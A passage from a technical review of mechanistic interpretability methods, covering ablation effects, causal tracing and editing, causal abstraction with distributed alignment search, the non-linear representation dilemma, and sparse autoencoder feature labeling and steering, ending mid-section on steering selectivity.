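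*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no other component takes over when one is removed. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit difference and a later neuron always responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. The neuron still responds to the head's output by the same rule, so the difference of 4 is not a repair, although it looks like one. Both numbers are correct, since 10 is the head's direct effect and 6 is its total effect.

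To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed those neurons in steps, from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 worked against the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the responses at the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

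This is good evidence against sudden takeover in that task. But the team picked the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The experiment also shows why the replacement value matters. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt removes different amounts of the signal, so two researchers who ablate the same neuron can get different effects.

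### Finding a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in a particular component, editing that component should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which in one example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. Restoring the original activations at a few neighbouring layers recovers some of the probability, and the layers that recover the most supposedly store the fact.

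The team then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing explained little more on other editing problems and with other methods, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model carries at another. If so, tracing may correctly locate the information, but its estimand differs from the effect of an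 edit. They studied only short factual prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and steering 16 random heads worked much less well, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

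Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering vectors with edits trained to make the model prefer truthful answers. With these edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched full fine-tuning, though none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

A successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location is special until researchers have tried other locations with equal effort. It also doesn't show where the unedited model computes truthfulness, because a trained edit can make an attention head do something it doesn't normally do. The same concern applies to methods that learn which subspace to patch.

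### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues audited the wording of 186 claims in interpretability papers. They rated each claim twice on a scale from association to intervention to counterfactual, once for what the method can establish and once for what the sentence appears to assert. They classed probing as association, and ablation, patching and steering as intervention. They classed wording such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual because it suggests a complete or unique mechanism. A claim has a gap when its wording is at a higher level than its method.

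Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) had a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Most gaps were one level, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels, as when a paper reports a probe's accuracy and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus, classify all the claims again. Agreement on the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the team's preset threshold of 0.6. Opus found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a single fixed prompt. Humans wrote the definitions, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction.

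The paper reports that its sample was not stratified and that its scoring treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". A paper also counted as having a gap if its abstract said "the circuit" but its text later acknowledged that other circuits may exist. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gaps rested only on such conventions lowered the rate to 47.0%. The paper also says the result should not be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

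Their own paper uses "encodes" in two senses, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. In the codebook for the audit, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, while in their checklist for other researchers, "X encodes Y" is a claim about association.

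## Matching internal states to the variables of an algorithm

Patching a component can show that it affects the verb a network produces. A more ambitious hypothesis is that the network solves a whole task in particular steps, such as making two comparisons and then combining the results. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to interventions on the network's internal states that have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes activation patching, ablation, concept erasure and steering as special cases of this idea.

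### What it takes to implement an algorithm

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the output is whether (a = b) equals (c = d). Psychologists use versions of it to test whether children and animals can compare relations as well as objects. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, "a = b" and "c = d", and outputs true if they agree. For the input (1, 1, 2, 3), the first is true and the second is false, so the output is false. Setting "a = b" to false, for example by copying its value from the input (4, 5, 6, 6), makes the two variables agree and changes the output to true.

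Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that works this way. A version of it for whole numbers from 1 to 9 has four neurons in its first layer:

h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, b − a), h3 = max(0, c − d), h4 = max(0, d − c)

The sum p = h1 + h2 is the distance between a and b, and q = h3 + h4 is the distance between c and d. The later layers answer "true" if

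|p − q| − 0.99(p + q) ≤ 0

On the base input (1, 1, 2, 3), the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1). The score is 0.01, so the network correctly outputs "false". On the source input (4, 5, 6, 6), the first layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying h1 and h2 from the source into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and the score falls to −1.98. The output changes to "true", as the algorithm predicts.

In general, let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

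τ(run(network with i)) = run(algorithm with ω(i))

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore add an alignment, which gives each variable its own group of neurons and leaves the rest unassigned. In the small network, h1 and h2 belong to "a = b", and h3 and h4 belong to "c = d".

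Interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer on every input. Suppose a rival algorithm also solves the task, but stores the first object, a, and does all the comparing at the end. A patch from (4, 5, 6, 6) doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, because changing a to 4 turns the base into (4, 1, 2, 3), for which the answer is also "true". A patch from (2, 2, 6, 7) does. If the patch carries "a = b", the answer stays "false". If it carries a, the base becomes (2, 1, 2, 3) and the answer changes to "true". In the small network, copying h1 and h2 from this source leaves the answer at "false", so these neurons don't store a.

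### Finding variables spread across neurons

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should produce "true". If a researcher assumes that h1 holds the first input and patches it, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

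The alignment is at fault, because the network has only rotated its inputs by 20°. Rotating the activations back gives the coordinates z1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and z2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equal x1 and x2. If the researcher patches z1 and then rotates the result by 20° again, the activation becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such coordinates by gradient descent. The function that re-expresses the activations is the alignment map, φ, and it has to be invertible so that the patched coordinates can be turned back into an activation. The researcher first picks a layer, an algorithm and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable. Training then repeats these steps:

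1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h_b and h_s.
2. Build the patched state h* = φ⁻¹(P₀φ(h_b) + P₁φ(h_s)). P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its value on the source. Its output, y*, is the counterfactual label.
4. Let the network finish its run from h*, and adjust φ to reduce the loss L(φ) = −Σ log p(y* | base, h*), summed over many pairs of inputs.

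The network's weights never change. To patch several variables at once, the researcher adds a source input and a term like P₁φ(h_s) for each. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates that belong to no variable as a home for activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour. If φ is a rotation and the variable has a single coordinate along the unit vector u, the patched state simplifies to

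h* = h_b + [u · (h_s − h_b)]u

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network outputs y*. When "true" and "false" are equally common, guessing gives 50%. In the original method, researchers chose the number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns this number.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. With 16 neurons per layer and random vectors as the objects, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer for the algorithm with both comparisons. The best alignment they found by searching groups of whole neurons reached 60%. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest set of neurons gave 73%. For the rival algorithm that stores the first object, IIA with DAS stayed close to 50% in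 every layer. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the training data, but the gap between the two algorithms on the same network is too large to be due to chance.

They then looked inside the subspace for "a = b". If the subspace held the two objects and later layers compared them, a second rotation should be able to find the first object within it. This scored 51%, so the network seems to have already made the comparison by that point and dropped the objects.

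The same check gave a different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace of layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. However, a second rotation found the identity of a word inside that subspace with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace apparently holds the two words, "taxi" and "car", rather than the relation between them. Patching both words also patches their relation, so the first test would give a high IIA in either case.

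### More than one algorithm can fit

A perfect IIA therefore shows that an algorithm fits the patches a researcher tried, but other algorithms may fit them too. Some of these are less detailed versions of the same algorithm. For example, a network that matches the algorithm with both comparisons also matches one with only "a = b" as an intermediate variable. Others are competing explanations, such as the algorithm that stores a word's identity, which scored up to 96% in the same layer of BERT. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even for a fixed network and a fixed algorithm.

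*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several of its subspaces. In such cases, the evidence supports a set of explanations that fit equally well, and the size of that set depends on which alignment maps researchers allow.

Without any map, each variable must have its own neurons. With a rotation or another linear map, each variable must have its own linear subspace, which is the same for every input, and replacing the contents of one subspace must not change the other variables. A subspace can have several dimensions, so it can represent a circular variable, such as the day of the week in some language models.

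Some networks break this assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred and its size stores the position. When a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace encodes only one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that has been found to encode a causal variable non-linearly. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and neural networks compute non-linear functions, so allowing non-linear maps looks reasonable.

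### Why an unrestricted map can fit anything

Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
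- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give one to each variable and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if computed with unlimited precision. The third can fail for some models with very large vocabularies but seems to hold in practice.

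The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For a layer with two coordinates, one for the variable and one spare, the map numbers every activation that the network can produce there and sends activation number n to the coordinates (n, n). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so determines the value of any variable.

When a researcher patches the first coordinate from source number m into base number n, the result is (m, n). No input produces these coordinates, so the map can send them to any activation that isn't already in use. Since m and n determine what the algorithm would output after the corresponding intervention, the map can send (m, n) to an activation from which the later layers produce that output. Small changes to such an activation don't change the output, so there are uncountably many to choose from and only countably many pairs to assign. The full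 proof repeats this layer by layer and extends each map to the whole activation space.

For instance, if n stands for (1, 1, 2, 3) and m for (4, 5, 6, 6), the map sends (m, n) to some activation that makes the network answer "true". Whoever built the map compared a with b and stored the result in it, so the network doesn't need to have made that comparison.

The map can't affect an ordinary run, because applying φ and then φ⁻¹ returns the original activation. This is the reason for assuming that the network solves the task. However, IIA counts only the patched runs, so a network that fails the task could still get a perfect score.

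### Alignments with random networks

The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find one. For flexible maps, they used RevNets, neural networks designed to be invertible. They scored all maps on patches not used in training.

They began with hierarchical equality and another three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with both comparisons was high in the first layer and much lower in the third, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a RevNet, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers, so whether the comparisons appear to be located in the early layers depends on the map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

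For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million, so the activations still contained the information about the object. But inputs that agreed on both comparisons had extremely similar activations, which probably made them hard for a RevNet to separate. A map trained on only 1,000 patches reached an IIA above 99% on those patches, but one trained on 1.28 million couldn't get past 55% even on its training data. So in practice, a RevNet of moderate size can't match every algorithm to every network.

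For language models, the team used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Copying this variable's value from a sentence that names the giver first should make the model wrongly answer "Kristi".

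Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. With RevNets as alignment maps, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task or any other. Two of the four sizes, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, still couldn't do the task after full training. RevNets could also align the algorithm with these trained models, though less accurately than before training. When the team repeated the experiment with five other training runs of the largest model, the results for random models held up in all but one run, where they found no good alignment.

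A third task gives the clearest evidence, because the right answer is known. Its output can be written in two equivalent ways:

(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C)

Here A, B and C are each a comparison between two objects. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "A and B" and "B and C" in particular neurons of its second layer. With linear maps, this algorithm had a perfect IIA in that layer, while the other algorithm had about 75%. Linear maps also identified the right algorithm when the team trained a network to use the other one. With RevNets, which are more flexible, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so IIA no longer showed which algorithm a network was using.

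Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but more flexible maps may find variables that aren't there. Researchers have no principled rule for deciding how flexible a map should be, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to keep the map linear. Linear maps picked out the right algorithm in the third task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their IIA on the indirect object task also rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference.

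The support is weaker than it looks. In the third task, training had placed the variables in separate neurons, so a linear map was bound to be adequate, and the experiment couldn't show what linear maps would miss if the encoding were different. A linear method also can't test whether encodings are linear, since a low IIA could mean either that the variable is absent or that its encoding is non-linear.

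Requiring the map to be linear does not rule out every false alignment. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map supplied part of the solution. Geiger and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they applied DAS to random networks with 16-dimensional inputs. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because DAS had more random structure to search. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can fit spurious features by combining a direction that matters with a neuron that has no effect.

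### Harder tests and simpler maps

Another response is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs, because a lookup table is useless for entries it doesn't contain. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still had a perfect IIA with a RevNet and a reasonably high one with a linear map.

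This is the most useful of the tests, because it separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, even when the map could be nonlinear. But the result depends on the type of generalisation, since the random model passed on new sentences and failed only on new names. In the task with two equivalent formulas, the test inputs were new random vectors, and flexible maps still fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. Distinguishing two algorithms requires test cases that a false alignment would get wrong, and these may not be obvious in advance.

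Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer RevNet had an almost perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including random initialization, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. One-layer and two-layer RevNets reached a perfect IIA only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only at the end. Reporting the simplest map that works at each checkpoint would reveal this change, which the eight-layer result alone would miss.

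It is hard to decide how much accuracy an extra layer must add to justify the added complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be. Besides control tasks, they proposed plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring the information needed to describe a probe, but never settled on one method. According to Sutter and colleagues, *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that compares causal methods on linguistic tasks, had already applied the idea of controlling for memorisation to these methods. It also found that they sometimes score above chance on random models.

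### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to let that class include every map. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised this problem earlier, arguing that claims about what a system computes become trivial if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that requiring the causes to match as well, which some had hoped would block the argument, isn't enough.

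Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that even a contrived alignment gives a researcher a set of interventions that control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. The alignment may still lack explanatory value. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training, rather than explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. For that, the variables must be ones the system itself uses in new situations. For example, if a child has learned to compare relations using shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the algorithm predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows.

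One of their examples shows how easily a false alignment can be constructed. A circuit computes two things directly from the inputs: D1, whether a = b, and D2, the final answer. It outputs D2 and never uses D1. If we define a new variable, E, that is true when D1 and D2 agree, then E always equals "c = d", so D1 and E look exactly like the two variables of the natural algorithm.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 3), D1 is true, and D2 and E are false. To set "a = b" to false while holding E fixed, the researcher has to make D1 false and D2 true. The output then changes to true, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the intervention has overwritten the final answer, and changing D1 alone would have left the output false.

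The map in this example is a single logic gate, so a complexity penalty would hardly count against it. A linear map can't make the exchange, because the required change to D2 depends on the current values of both variables. Testing on new inputs wouldn't help either if the circuit handles them correctly, because E would still match "c = d". The alignment is misleading because it treats D1 as a step toward the answer. A researcher can discover this only by intervening on the circuit's own variables, and in a trained network nobody knows beforehand which variables those are.

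Geiger, Harding and Icard take some comfort from how hard the contrived maps are to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. RevNets did fail to learn them for the algorithm that stores the first object, but they learned perfect alignments for random language models. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps, better supports their case for prediction as the standard. It found that locating causal variables helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the researchers changed the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

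## Sparse features: what activates them and what they change

Unlike distributed alignment search, which requires the researcher to specify which variable to look for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no starting hypothesis. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. The approach assumes that a network can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that only a few are present at a time.

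An encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions cap the number of active features instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 2,304-dimensional activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, allowing 80 to 320 features to be active at once.

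The model's output doesn't appear anywhere in this objective. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations well using directions that no later layer reads.

### Labels from text and labels from effects

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so the usual method is to run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. *Position* (Joshi et al.) classifies this as observational evidence. A good label predicts when the feature will be active, but it doesn't establish what the feature does.

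The text that activates a feature can differ in topic from the text the feature makes the model produce. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

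Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label features by their effects. VocabProj multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into logits, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then writes a description from either list. Only TokenChange intervenes on the model. VocabProj estimates the effect from the weights, so it leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers.

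They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

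On SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), activation-based descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Activation-based descriptions did better than the other two on the input test. Combining the methods worked best on both tests, and the best combinations passed the output test about 66% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

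Activation-based labels also depend on which texts the researcher uses. Researchers call a feature dead if none of these texts activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled dead features from Gemma-2-2B and built new prompts from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had listed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP, another part of each layer.

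### Choosing features to steer with

Amplifying a feature that is active on texts about a topic often fails to make a model write about that topic. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly does nothing, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" but isn't active on it. Amplifying that feature by the right amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

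They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes according to the same projection that VocabProj uses. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the score is

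(1 − r/|V|) · p

minus the same quantity without the intervention. Among 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, few scored high on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

In experiments by Arad and colleagues, removing features with output scores below 0.1 improved SAE steering scores by 86% at one layer of Gemma-2-9B (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at another (from 0.387 to 0.470). They report that removing these features makes steering two to three times as effective, but that compares their filtered results with the 0.191 and 0.140 published for SAEs at those layers in AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods.

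Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The output score therefore helps predict which features will steer well, but it doesn't help with concepts whose features fail. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Many methods instead steer with a group of features, chosen by how differently they activate on examples with and without the desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that adding more top-ranked features soon stopped helping and sometimes did harm. They also combined the 50 highest-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these combinations steered better than the top 100 features did, although the best of 32 draws would probably look good by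 chance.

Part of the problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these may rank low even though they steer well. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. For one method of steering Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text, this raised the success rate from 71.3% to 75.5%, but most of the gains they report are smaller.

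### Why a good reconstruction leaves the features open

If reconstruction error were the only criterion, any invertible mixing of the features would do equally well. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but it can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "French" and "legal text" by perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂, so that its activation on a French contract is d₁ + d₂. An SAE with one feature for each concept reconstructs this exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, but its strength is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

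An SAE with room for a third feature can therefore lower its loss by learning one for French legal text. The "French" feature would then be inactive on French contracts, even though the model still represents them as French. A researcher who switched off the "French" feature would see no effect on a French contract, and could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that the contract is in French.

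To measure how often SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real data, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth kind, which fixes the number of active features for every activation, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

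Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder was partly or wholly fixed at random values. The partly or wholly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The second result matters more here because it comes from interventions. Even a successful edit doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own variables.

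One of these baselines was only partly random, because each feature could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting direction.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE using text that activated them, then judged whether highlighted tokens in other passages fitted the labels. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored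 about as well for random models as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the team gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations.

Feature labels for a model with random weights can be perfectly accurate. If a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday", the label "the word 'Tuesday'" will predict its activations whether the model is trained or random. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, but the network hasn't learned to use them.

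Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average label scores can't show that SAEs have learned something interesting, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

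### Learning from differences between texts

The theorems on latent causal variables solve the mixing problem by adding information about what varies separately. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this idea to language models. Their example is a pair of product descriptions, one of a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the other of an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame. It takes five concepts to describe either frame, but only three of them differ. A sparse shift autoencoder represents the difference between two texts instead of each text separately:

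1. Take pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. Nobody has to know which.
2. Record the model's final-layer activations for the two texts, z and z̃, and subtract them to get δ = z̃ − z. If activations are a linear function of concepts, z = Ac, then every concept the texts share cancels out. This leaves δ = A_V δ_c, where V is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair and δ_c is how much each one changed.
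3. Train a linear encoder r and decoder q (each with a constant offset) to minimise the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², while keeping the average of Σ|r(δ)_j| below a limit.
4. Use each column of the decoder as a steering vector.

Without the limit in the third step, the data determine the features only up to an invertible linear mixing. Suppose that a change of tense moves the activation along (1, 0) and a change of sentiment moves it along (1, 1). One pair of texts differs in tense by 2, another differs in sentiment by 3, and a third differs in both by the same amounts. The differences are (2, 0), (3, 3) and (5, 3). With the true directions, the autoencoder needs one feature for each of the first two pairs and two for the third, or four in total. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs five because (3, 3) takes two features, so the true directions give the sparser code.

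If every pair differed in both tense and sentiment, by amounts that varied independently, both codes would need two features for almost every pair, and sparsity would not favor either code. If the two concepts always changed in the same proportion, one feature could represent both, and steering with it would always change both.

The proof therefore requires that, for any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first without the second and others change the second without the first. A pair may still change several concepts. With three concepts, it is enough for some pairs to change the first and second, some the first and third, and some the second and third. Under this condition, the method identifies the varying concepts up to order and scale. To find out which concept each steering vector changes, a researcher has to apply it and read the model's output.

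Two other assumptions are harder to meet. The activations must be linear in the concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, but switching a text from English to French looks more like an all-or-nothing change.

To test the method on Gemma-2-2B, the team found the feature most correlated with each known concept and averaged these correlations, so that 1 is a perfect score:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
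|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts, both able to change in a pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first two rows use simple word pairs made for the purpose, and the other three use existing datasets. The large advantage in the first row comes from a case that suits the theory well. On the existing datasets, the lead over ordinary SAEs is smaller, and probes, which need labels, do better.

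Higher correlations generally went with steering vectors that were closer to the direction of the true change. But when Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more features than there were varying concepts, the correlations fell substantially while the steering vectors improved. Good steering may therefore not require identifying each concept with a single feature.

### Whether steering changes one concept at a time

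Most studies of steering check only whether the intended concept changed. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also checked whether other concepts changed. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

By observational measures, the features looked well separated. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about 10 of them to read it well. The team then took the feature most correlated with each value of a concept, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest normal strength. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log odds of every value changed. Selectivity is

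|change in the target value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

A score of 1 means that the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one. These are the average scores when two of the concepts had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 in the SAE's training data:

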